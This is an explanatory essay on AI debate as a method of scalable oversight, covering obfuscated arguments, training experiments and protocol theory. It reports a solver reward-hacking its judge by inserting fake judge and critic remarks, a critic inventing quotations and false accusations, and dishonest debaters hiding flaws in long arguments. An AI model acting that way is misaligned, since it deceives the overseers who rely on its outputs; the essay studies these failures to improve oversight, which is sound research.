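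The solutions improved while the judge got worse, which is possible because even a poor judge can accept correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. A correct answer then doubles the solver's chance of reward, so training still pushes the solver in the right direction. But a rejection is almost no evidence that a solution is wrong, because the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 90% of incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Debate can therefore work as training even when it is a poor way to find out whether a particular solution is right, which is what a juror or a patient needs it for.

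Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition math, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read only the solution in one condition, and in the other it also read a short critique written by the same model. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

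Without a critic, the solutions improved at first and then got worse, while the judge's rewards kept rising. The solver learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or a critic, and was doing so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. It then stayed near its peak instead of falling. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

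They also told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. They suggest that correct answers were the easier way to win. If so, this is some evidence for the original hope that lying is harder than telling the truth, at least in competition math. But the solver without a critic also learned to ignore the instruction, and only later began to exploit the judge.

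The critic's behavior was less encouraging. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. In preliminary runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply kept the weakened judge more accurate, so rebuttals may matter more when the judge is weak and the critic is dishonest.

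In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are willing to let the critic lie because only the solver's answers matter after training. They admit that the actual critic fell short of this ideal because it resorted to capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws.

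Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a further test that comes close to separating finding the truth from getting it across (*f* and *g* in the earlier table). They trained the critic on solutions whose correctness they knew. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. It could evidently learn to recognize a wrong answer but had difficulty persuading the judge, which the researchers describe as possibly too stubborn or too inconsistent. This looks like the doctor's problem in the *Gorgias* rather than obfuscation.

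It is unclear whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this without training any models. For each of 28 problems in coding, logic and formal proof, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then work out how accurate the solutions would be if the solver, the critic or both always used whichever of ten attempts the judge rated best.

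On the coding problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, a small-scale version of reward hacking. Adding a critic corrected this. Selecting the critic's most effective critiques made no measurable difference, though a small effect can't be ruled out. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues got no benefit from critics that did not learn during training. The results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten attempts optimizes against the judge far less than a long training run does. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver learns to get around it.

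Arcadia Alignment also noticed that an honest critic can lose the judge's trust. To save money, the researchers did not let the critics reason in private before writing. The critics often named several flaws, realized they were mistaken, and only then found a real one. By that point the judge had good reason to doubt them. A person who thinks aloud in front of a jury could lose to a rehearsed opponent for the same reason.

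The experiments suggest that who benefits from skill depends on the rules of the debate. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides had the same opportunities, one of them was right, and the judge could trust the quotations. In the training experiments, the critic had to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones, and better rhetoric could make both kinds of attack more effective. A debate between equally skilled models can therefore still favor one side if one role is easier than the other.

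### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges who have already made up their minds are harder to help than judges with no stake in the question, such as those judging questions about a science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for and against the claim, or one copy argued a randomly chosen side. In both cases, the models could cite reference sources.

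| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Skeptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only for people with mainstream views, mainly because hearing from a lone adviser led them from a right answer to a wrong one 23% of the time, compared with 9% for debate. The published version of the study, by Rahman and colleagues, adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points.

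The data also show that a lone adviser changing a judge's mind is only weak evidence that the adviser is right. When the adviser was right and the judge was wrong, the judge switched 75% of the time. When the adviser was wrong and the judge was right, the judge switched 51% of the time. A switch therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of the adviser, close to Carol's.

*Confirmation bias* tested a more reliable adviser. In its first study, 192 people answered hard questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. When an adviser is usually right, a more skeptical judge catches some of its mistakes but also rejects some of its correct answers. In a second study,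 people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even in the false ones.

AI judges respond quite differently to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% after debates in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. The drop was not quite statistically reliable, but a debate that helps one judge still may not help another.

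In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues, with no opponent arguing the other side. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These methods seem to have worked largely by getting the models to pack their messages with information, which resembles a Gish gallop.

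This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive lone advisers made judges less accurate. It doesn't show what would have happened if another model had challenged the false claims.

### Why these results say little about obfuscated arguments

In nearly all these experiments, a competent opponent could find what was wrong with a false answer. The stories are short enough for a debater to search for the relevant passage. A debater can refute a wrong answer to a coding problem with one input that makes the program fail, or a wrong answer to a logic puzzle with one square that doesn't fit the pattern. A false claim about masks usually conflicts with a source that the other side can cite. The experiments therefore show what happens when the honest side can point to evidence against the false answer, which Barnes could not do with the two pipes.

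Competition math comes closer, because a solution can contain a subtle error in a long chain of steps. But Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the final answer was right. Even if the critic exposes a bad step, the answer may still be correct, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. They note that this removes some of debate's theoretical benefit, which is that the judge only has to check one small point. The critic could also win by knowing that the answer was wrong, without knowing why.

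Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscated arguments problem "does not directly apply" to their work, because the theory assumes a different form of debate. That is true of the formal results, but in practice a solver in their format could still write a program so tangled that neither the solver nor the critic could find the bug. Their experiments did not reward solvers for doing so. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* leaves open the possibility that stronger models could discover obfuscated arguments.

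Averages could also hide the problem. If obfuscated arguments were possible on 5% of the questions in an experiment, and on those questions they cut the honest side's chance of winning from 85% to 50%, overall accuracy would fall only from 85% to 83.25%. Researchers would need about 6,800 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small with a standard test, and Rahman and colleagues had 448.

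Barnes discussed this in 2025 with Irving and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. A researcher there said that scalable oversight experiments since the original work had been underpowered, in several ways, for detecting obfuscated arguments. Barnes agreed and wanted experiments with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She thought researchers should ask whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, as her team had done in 2019. Testing only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin requires many debates, so each one gets few resources and has to be shallow.

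Some of these results look weaker by her standard. An accuracy of 88% is impressive next to 60%, but it falls short of the 90% her team was aiming for, and 70% on claims about COVID-19 falls far short. If a judge is wrong 12% of the time and nobody knows why, obfuscation could explain some of those mistakes.

### An experiment that would separate the two failures

If every question contained a suitable argument, researchers would need only about 30 debates in each condition, rather than thousands, to detect a drop from 85% to 50%. Judges could then spend hours on each debate. The hard part is producing arguments with a flaw that the experimenters can locate but the debaters cannot.

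Experimenters could use a set of company accounts with several thousand entries and falsify one entry so that the reported profit is too high. Checking an entry means comparing it with a contract and a receipt, which takes several minutes. Both debaters see the true bank balance, so they know that the reported profit is wrong, but they have time to check only a few dozen entries. The dishonest debater defends the reported profit to a judge who has not seen the bank balance, and the honest debater has to persuade the judge that it is too high.

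The experimenters would then vary two things independently. They would tell some honest debaters which entry is false and leave the others to search for it. They would also have some dishonest debaters practise persuading judges, while the rest argue plainly. If honest debaters lose mainly because of obfuscation, those told which entry is false should win, even against a practised opponent. If they lose mainly because of rhetoric, knowing the entry should help little unless the opponent argues plainly.

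For each debate, the experimenters should record whether the honest debater knew that the profit was wrong, whether they could name the false entry, and whether the judge believed them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured something like the first and third. They did not ask the critic to identify the faulty step, which is the measurement that would reveal an obfuscated argument.

A further set of debates could give both sides the practice. This would test the two-failure view's prediction that greater skill helps judges only when the honest side can find the flaw. Khan and colleagues found that persuasive debaters help judges, but they used questions where the honest side can find the flaw.

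Accounts are an artificial example because the experimenters put the error in one place. In the discussion with Barnes, one of the institute's researchers suggested a more natural kind of question, such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but valid proof, so the honest debater would have no false step to point to and would have to argue about which proof a textbook would be likely to choose. Such questions are closer to the judgments people want from experts, but it would be harder to tell why a debater lost.

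## Whether rules of debate can defeat obfuscated arguments

Barnes didn't know which step to attack in the debate about the two pipes, so she could not have won by arguing better, but she might have won under different rules. Since 2023, researchers have designed debates in which an honest debater can win without finding the flaw, or can find it with reasonable effort. They have proved that these debates work for some arguments and that, under a common assumption, no debate can handle the others with reasonable effort.

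### Writing out the whole argument

The simplest remedy, which also takes the most work, is for Alice, who defends an answer, to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Her opponent, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice wins if the step is right; otherwise Bob does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that the honest side can always win this kind of debate with only slightly more computation than the argument itself takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

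One of their examples is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert would normally have to read an entire contract to rate it. In the debate, a second model reads the contract and objects to a passage, and the expert looks only at that passage.

Alice cannot hide an error this way, because Bob can read everything before he chooses a step. Under the 2019 rules, he had to pick one half of her argument before he saw how she would defend it.

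People often disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version that uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of its methods. She estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob objects, several people assess the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find the flaw.

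Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long argument. If every probability is off by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer is off by at most *Kδ*, where *K* is the largest factor by which the errors can grow. The number of human judgments rises with *K*². For an argument of 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, the method saves work only if *K* is well below 100, but *K* can be close to 10,000 when every step matters.

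The larger difficulty is that the whole argument may be too long to write. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that make sense to it, and each of these takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument then has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the obvious shortcut, in which Alice writes out the first 1,000 steps and justifies only the one that Bob challenges. She writes 2,000 steps instead of a million, but Bob again has to choose which step to challenge before he sees its justification. If neither of them knows which of the 1,000 steps is wrong, the obfuscated argument still works.

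The same post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. If she claims to know that a huge number has no factors in certain ranges, Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of her about the product, whose factors he already knows. A reader asked why the copy wouldn't just say it didn't know. The reply was that saying so could count against Alice only if the two problems were similar enough, and nobody knew how to define "similar enough". For some problems, Bob also can't easily make up an example whose answer he knows. The researchers moved on to a different approach.

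Mathematicians can sometimes write a proof in Lean, a formal language, and have a program check every step, so that nobody's skill at arguing matters. A proof with a million steps and one error fails, even if no person could have found the error. In the RSA-2048 example, only the honest debater could write a proof in Lean, because the dishonest debater's claim is false.

People still have to make sure the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but the checker is stricter than a human reader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a Lean proof of their theorem about probabilistic judgments, and they tell readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the Lean version over the paper. Most questions about contracts or caffeine, though, have no formal statement that a program could check.

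### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in July 2026, Bob no longer has to say where the error is. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The system draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
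2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The system uses these probabilities to draw at random which subclaims count as true, and works out whether the main claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
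5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. With *k* rounds still to come, her reward is

*rᵏ* × *a* × (*m* − *p*).

Here *p* is Bob's probability for the current claim, and *m* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. Alice's call, *a*, is +1 for "too low," −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right." Because *r* is less than 1, the stakes rise as the debate goes on.

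In the formal logic argument with one error among 1,024 claims, Alice says that *F* is true, although both debaters know it is false, and Bob gives it a probability of 0%. She then asserts *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. Bob knows that exactly one of these is false but not which, so he gives each of them 50% and adds that they cannot both be true. These answers are consistent with his 0% for *F*, so Alice gains nothing by claiming that 0% is too low.

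She picks one of the two and divides it again. Bob gives each of the new claims 75%, and at the next level 87.5%. At the tenth level he gives the last claim a probability of 1,023/1,024. If Alice calls this too low, she is right 1,023 times out of 1,024 and gains 1/1,024 each time, but she loses 1,023/1,024 the one time she is wrong. On average she gains nothing, and she does no better by calling it too high.

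Under the old rules, Bob had to guess at every level and lost 1,023 times out of 1,024. Under the new rules, his ignorance doesn't hurt him as long as Alice is equally ignorant. Alice does worse by lying, because she would have earned the small reward in step 1 by admitting that *F* was false.

Real arguments are seldom this simple, and it isn't obvious that Bob can always find suitable probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in a sense, he can. They start by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's abilities could distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities until it can't. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, however hard the questions are.

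Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows only that Bob could compute good probabilities with somewhat more effort than Alice spends, and training would have to find them. His effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each division, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. Bob also needs access to everything Alice can work out, which is plausible if they are two copies of one model but not if Alice is much stronger.

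### When an honest argument survives

Rules that always paid Alice nothing would also stop her from profiting by lying, so the protocol has to reward her for telling the truth. Suppose that she makes *d* divisions between the original question and the judge, and that a number *ρ* measures how fragile her argument is. The revised paper proves two things:

- **Completeness.** If Alice answers everything correctly, she earns at least 1/*ρᵈ*⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
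- **Soundness.** Against any Alice, some Bob with not much more computation can keep her average earnings to *P*/*ρᵈ*⁺¹ + *η*. Here *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly, and *η* is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

An Alice who is right 60% of the time can therefore earn little more than 60% of what an honest one is sure of.

Completeness holds only if Alice can answer every subclaim she introduces and if her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with factor *ρ* if errors grow at most *ρ* times from the subclaims to the main claim:

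if Bob is off by at most *ε* on each subclaim, he is off by at most *ρε* on the main claim.

Without stability, Bob can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and rests on 100 subclaims, all of which must hold. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false, so he gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 99%. These probabilities are consistent. Alice knows that all 100 subclaims are true, but whichever one she picks, Bob's probability is off by only one percentage point.

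With a stable argument, Bob cannot spread his error so thinly. Suppose *ρ* = 4 and there are three divisions. If Bob gives a true claim 0%, he is off by 100 points. To stay consistent, he must be off by at least 25 points on some subclaim, then by about 6 points a level below, and by about 1.6 points on the claim that goes to the judge. Because the stakes quadruple every round, this last error adds 1/64 to his loss, while denying the claim at the start reduced it by only 1/256.

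The revision corrects an error in the 2025 definition of stability. The old definition considered only cases where Bob's probability for each subclaim was nearly right given how the earlier subclaims had turned out, which left out correlated errors. Suppose 99 studies are sound, but Bob says there is a 1% chance that a faulty instrument spoiled every one of them. He is off by only one percentage point on each study. But if the first study comes out as spoiled in the random draw, he is certain that the second is spoiled too, so the old definition did not cover this case.

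The revised definition uses his error on each subclaim separately, so it covers him, but it also weakens the guarantee. The earlier version assumed that errors would be smaller on the main claim than on the subclaims. In this example, the error on a conclusion drawn from all 99 studies is one point, the same as for each study, so *ρ* cannot be less than 1.

### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

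In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposed simpler rules that work for the same class of arguments. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and if he is right, he wins immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim and the debate continues on that subclaim. The judge checks the final claim.

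To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

*ρ* is the minimum of Σ *tᵢ*, where every *tᵢ* ≥ 0 and the *tᵢ* in each set of errors that would overturn the conclusion sum to at least 1.

Complexity theorists call this number *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is the same *ρ* as in the revised definition of stability. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of *ρ*, so he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking one. He needs to know how her argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false.

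The table returns to the 99 papers, where a majority decides, and adds a proof in which all 99 steps must hold.

| Alice's claim | Fewest errors that overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance that one check catches a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 66/17, or about 4 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 steps hold | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

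If the debaters have agreed on a limit of 4, Alice may defend the first claim but loses at once if she makes the second. Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be certain of catching her in the second case. Forbidding the second claim seems reasonable when people are the judges. If they misjudge even one paper in a hundred, they will probably make about one mistake among the 99, and a mistake about one of the 50 papers in the majority would reverse a 50 to 49 result.

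Debate saves even more human judgments when it has several levels. Suppose each paper's conclusion rests on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, always with a two-thirds majority. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. A single debate catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer, and 300 debates with one human judgment each would catch a false conclusion about 99% of the time.

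A chain of steps that must all hold has a sensitivity equal to its number of steps, and dividing it into smaller parts doesn't reduce this. In the argument from formal logic, each claim depends on only two others, so every division has a sensitivity of 2 and would fall within a limit of 4. But over ten levels the sensitivities multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is the number of claims at the bottom.

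These rules have practical advantages over prover-estimator debate. Bob can calculate his best strategy without studying Alice's, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only that lying gives no advantage on average.

### Why better rules may not exist

The October paper also proves that no other rules can do much better. The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single honest checker who sees the whole structure of the argument. Suppose this checker may look up *m* human judgments. Some set of errors will then overturn the conclusion while having at most an *m*/*ρᵈ* chance of affecting the checker's verdict. A checker who is to be right with probability 1 − *δ*, whether or not the argument is sound, therefore needs at least

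(1 − 2*δ*) *ρᵈ*

judgments. For a ten-level argument in which every claim rests on two others that must both hold, being right 90% of the time takes at least 820 of the 1,024 possible checks. Having Bob do the checking doesn't get around this, because the limit counts his judgments too. In doubly-efficient debate, the human judge can settle a dispute with one check only because Bob has already gone through everything.

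The limit depends on the usual assumption that human judgment is a black box. Under that assumption, the only way to find out how a person would judge a claim is to ask them or, for a debater, to predict their answer one claim at a time. Complexity theory has much more powerful methods when the verifier can inspect the computation itself. But using them here would require something like the source code of human judgment, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes as implausible. Weaker knowledge of how people judge might still help, as might Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

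A judge may not need an opposing debater if the argument is robust enough to errors. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed methods for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction *ε* of the human judgments are wrong. The judge questions a single AI system and checks a number of judgments that depends mainly on 1/*ε*. Chen, Kalai and Xi sought an alternative to debate because debate requires one of the two systems to be truthful, which may not be realistic.

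In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) made this more efficient by restoring the system to a saved state between questions, so that its answer to one question cannot depend on the others. They tested the method with an image classifier in place of the human judge. The checker consulted the classifier about 76 times to check computations that used it up to 67 million times.

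These methods need an exact description of the computation in advance, which few real arguments have. But they suggest that when an argument is sturdy, the opponent mainly helps by choosing which part to check, and random selection can do that too. Neither side's skill at arguing matters much, except when it affects the judge's verdict on a single small claim.

That exception matters because wording can sway real people. Suppose judges tend to believe any claim with a positive tone. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can phrase the false ones in a positive tone, and Bob loses when he correctly gives them low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems their protocol leaves open. The new rules therefore address obfuscation but don't make judges any harder to sway with wording, as one would expect if these are two different failures.

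### A test with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in prover-estimator debate. They mainly used a Llama model with one billion parameters, but also tried versions with three and eight billion. The questions came from a reading test with passages several thousand words long, and stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. They trained Bob after every batch of debates to make his probabilities match the judge's verdicts on the subclaims, and trained Alice after every fifth batch.

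Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. By one measure, her behavior hardly moved from that of the original model. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, her subclaims had little to do with one another, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50% even though he could read the passage. The largest model did no better after 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

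In their abstract, Guan and Hou say the models either exploited Bob's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The results fit the second description better, since an Alice who barely changed cannot have learned to exploit anyone. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches, not merely to scale. But they also list small models, short debates and noisy verdicts as likely causes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

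The test is weak evidence about obfuscated arguments because the debates contained none. Guan and Hou kept the debates short and did not plant hidden flaws. Bob also learned from a stronger model's verdicts on individual subclaims, which nobody could provide if the subclaims were too hard to settle. Still, the protocol taught the models nothing on ordinary reading questions, so it is some way from practical use.

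### The true arguments that get rejected

Barnes admired the technical work on prover-estimator debate but did not think it solved the examples she and Christiano had given in 2020. In her 2025 discussion with Irving and his colleagues, she said she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. The difficulty was telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. She had never disputed that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

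Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If an honest argument is unstable, Alice may fail to earn her reward, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain. A developer would also notice, because her average reward would fall below the level the theory predicts for honest answers. The one exception is that debaters who make a fragile argument stable by adding evidence must use independent evidence, and the protocol can't check that they have.

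This is a good reply for a developer who can set a question aside, but less so for a patient or a jury, who have to decide anyway. It also leaves a gap in training, because Alice may get no more reward for honesty than for lying when she knows the truth but has only a fragile argument for it.

Bob can answer a fragile argument the same way whether or not it is sound, and Alice gains almost nothing in either case. The table shows what happens when neither debater can point to an error in a fragile argument.

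| Argument | Judge gives unrefuted claims the benefit of the doubt | Rules limit fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy, true conclusion | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Sturdy in form, false conclusion | Usually finds an error | Usually finds an error |
| Fragile, true conclusion | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Fragile, false conclusion | Accepts it | Rejects it |

The two fragile arguments get the same verdict in each column. The new rules replace one kind of mistake with another, which is an improvement if believing a falsehood is worse than missing a truth.

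Barnes hoped for rules that would use what the debaters know, such as that a mistake in the short proof about RSA-2048 would be easy to find but a factor of the number would not. With rules that distinguished these cases, a judge could trust some fragile arguments, but nobody has found such rules.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a different way to divide the work. The questions that matter may come in two kinds: those like mathematics, where every step matters, and those like most science, where many imperfect pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Debaters could then prove the first kind in Lean and debate the second. They offer this as an optimistic hope, and some physics arguments seem to fall between the two kinds.

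In the debate about the pipes, a limit on fragility would probably have helped Barnes. The argument from Bernoulli's principle would have earned no credit for going unrefuted, and her own argument about perpetual motion was short enough to check completely. But the two honest physics arguments that she and Christiano partly wrote out had about 30 points each. If all 30 points are necessary, the sensitivity is 30, and under a limit of 4 a debater who presented all 30 in a single division would lose despite being right. It is still unknown how often honest arguments outside mathematics are this fragile.

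## What to believe when no one can find the flaw

Suppose a judge who knew no physics had listened to Barnes's debate about the two pipes. Neither Barnes nor the judge could have said what was wrong with the argument from Bernoulli's principle. But Barnes had her own reasons to think its conclusion was false, while the judge had only what the two sides said, so they need not have come away believing the same thing.

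### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that people can still know something after meeting an argument against it that they cannot fault. He calls an argument *apparently flawless* for someone who has understood it, spent a reasonable time on it, finds each step compelling, and has at most a vague hunch about what is wrong. Some cases are uncontroversial. Many people know that things move but can't say where Zeno's arguments that nothing moves go wrong. A murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon may have no idea how they got there, but still knows who committed the murder.

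Fantl thinks the same holds for some controversial questions. Clever people look for convincing arguments on every side of these questions, and they often use methods that a layperson can't reliably assess. Someone who knows the truth should therefore expect to meet an argument against it that they can't fault, and learns little from meeting one. Fantl draws on the philosopher Tom Kelly's suggestion that people should ask what best explains their failure to find a flaw. The best explanation is often their own limitations.

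How much confidence a person should lose depends on how surprising the failure is. Let *M* mean that the argument is misleading and *AF* that it is apparently flawless. Bayes' theorem gives

P(*M* | *AF*) = P(*AF* | *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*AF*).

Suppose Barnes was 99% sure that the argument about the pipes was misleading, and that a sound argument would always have seemed flawless to her.

| Chance that she would miss the flaw in a misleading argument of this kind | Her confidence that it is misleading, after finding no flaw |
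|---|---|
| 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |

A short argument in her own field belongs near the bottom of the table, because she would normally catch a mistake in it. We can't expect either debater to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so it belongs at the top.

Fantl concludes that amateurs can often keep their knowledge more easily than experts. An amateur can say "I wouldn't have spotted the mistake anyway," while an expert who finds no mistake has more reason to worry. Ballantyne questions this claim in *Let Me Think About It More*, and Fantl has defended it in a reply. Obfuscated arguments seem to be an exception in any case, because being better at judging any particular step is little help to an expert in choosing which of a thousand steps to examine. Fantl mentions that complexity can hide flaws, and he admits that his principle about amateurs doesn't explain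 why a great mathematician may dismiss an ingenious new proof that 1 = 0.

### A thousand credible steps

It may still seem odd to accept every step of an argument and reject the whole. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a similar puzzle, the *preface paradox*. An author has checked each statement in her book and believes it, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

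The puzzle is less troubling when put in terms of probabilities. If a book contains 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The author can be nearly certain of each statement and still expect at least one mistake.

The steps of an obfuscated argument are not independent, which makes things worse. In the argument from formal logic, each of the 1,024 claims at the bottom has about a 99.9% chance of being true. If they were independent, the argument would again have about a 37% chance of being free of error. But exactly one of them is false, so the chance is zero. If the claims were instead either all true or all false, it would be 99.9%. One can therefore infer almost nothing about the credibility of the whole argument from the credibility of its steps without knowing how the errors are related.

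This makes the honest debater's position coherent, but it doesn't show that she is right. A dishonest debater can say with as much justification that a sound argument with 1,000 steps probably contains a mistake. If the steps are unlikely to all be right, the argument only weakly supports its conclusion, which may still be true. Barnes needed a separate argument, the one from perpetual motion, to show that the conclusion about the pipes was false.

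### Whether this is dogmatism

One objection is that this policy would let people keep any belief they liked. Fantl accepts the word "dogmatism" for his view, and he discusses a puzzle that philosophers usually credit to Saul Kripke. If I know that Tom stole the book, then I know that any evidence of his innocence is misleading, so I could apparently decide now to ignore it all. Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can change what I know. Once I hear a good alibi, I may no longer know that Tom is guilty, and then I no longer know that the alibi is misleading.

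Fantl agrees with Harman about unexpected evidence. He considers a patient whose surgeon has diagnosed a broken wrist bone. In another doctor's office, the patient sees the X-ray with a note beside it, "No visible fracture." The patient can't read X-rays and no longer knows that the bone is broken, because such a note would be unlikely if the bone were broken. If the patient had known all along that an employer's doctor would write such a note whether or not the bone was broken, the note would carry little weight.

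This is a good reply for people who really do know. But people who are wrong usually feel that they know too, and they can give the same reply to dismiss a sound argument. Fantl himself warns that people find imaginary flaws in arguments they dislike. His policy may be even riskier when used carelessly, since it doesn't require people to name a flaw.

The damage is limited because the policy covers only arguments in which a person would probably find no flaw even if they were misleading. It doesn't justify ignoring a plain observation. Barnes could consistently have ignored the argument from Bernoulli's principle and promised to change her mind if water from one pipe went farther.

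Small losses of confidence also add up. In the second row of the table, one argument takes Barnes from 99% to 98%, which she may hardly notice. Ten such independent arguments would take her to about 9%. Someone who dismisses each new argument as if it were the first is making a mistake, unless the arguments come from a source, such as a debater skilled at obfuscation, that could produce them whether or not the conclusion was true.

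### Grounds that a debate cannot convey

The honest debater may not have an argument as tidy as the one from perpetual motion. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways of knowing things, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from many examples. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. A physicist's sense that an argument is fishy comes from patterns, and according to a reply to a reader of their post, debate probably doesn't work well for supervising that kind of knowledge.

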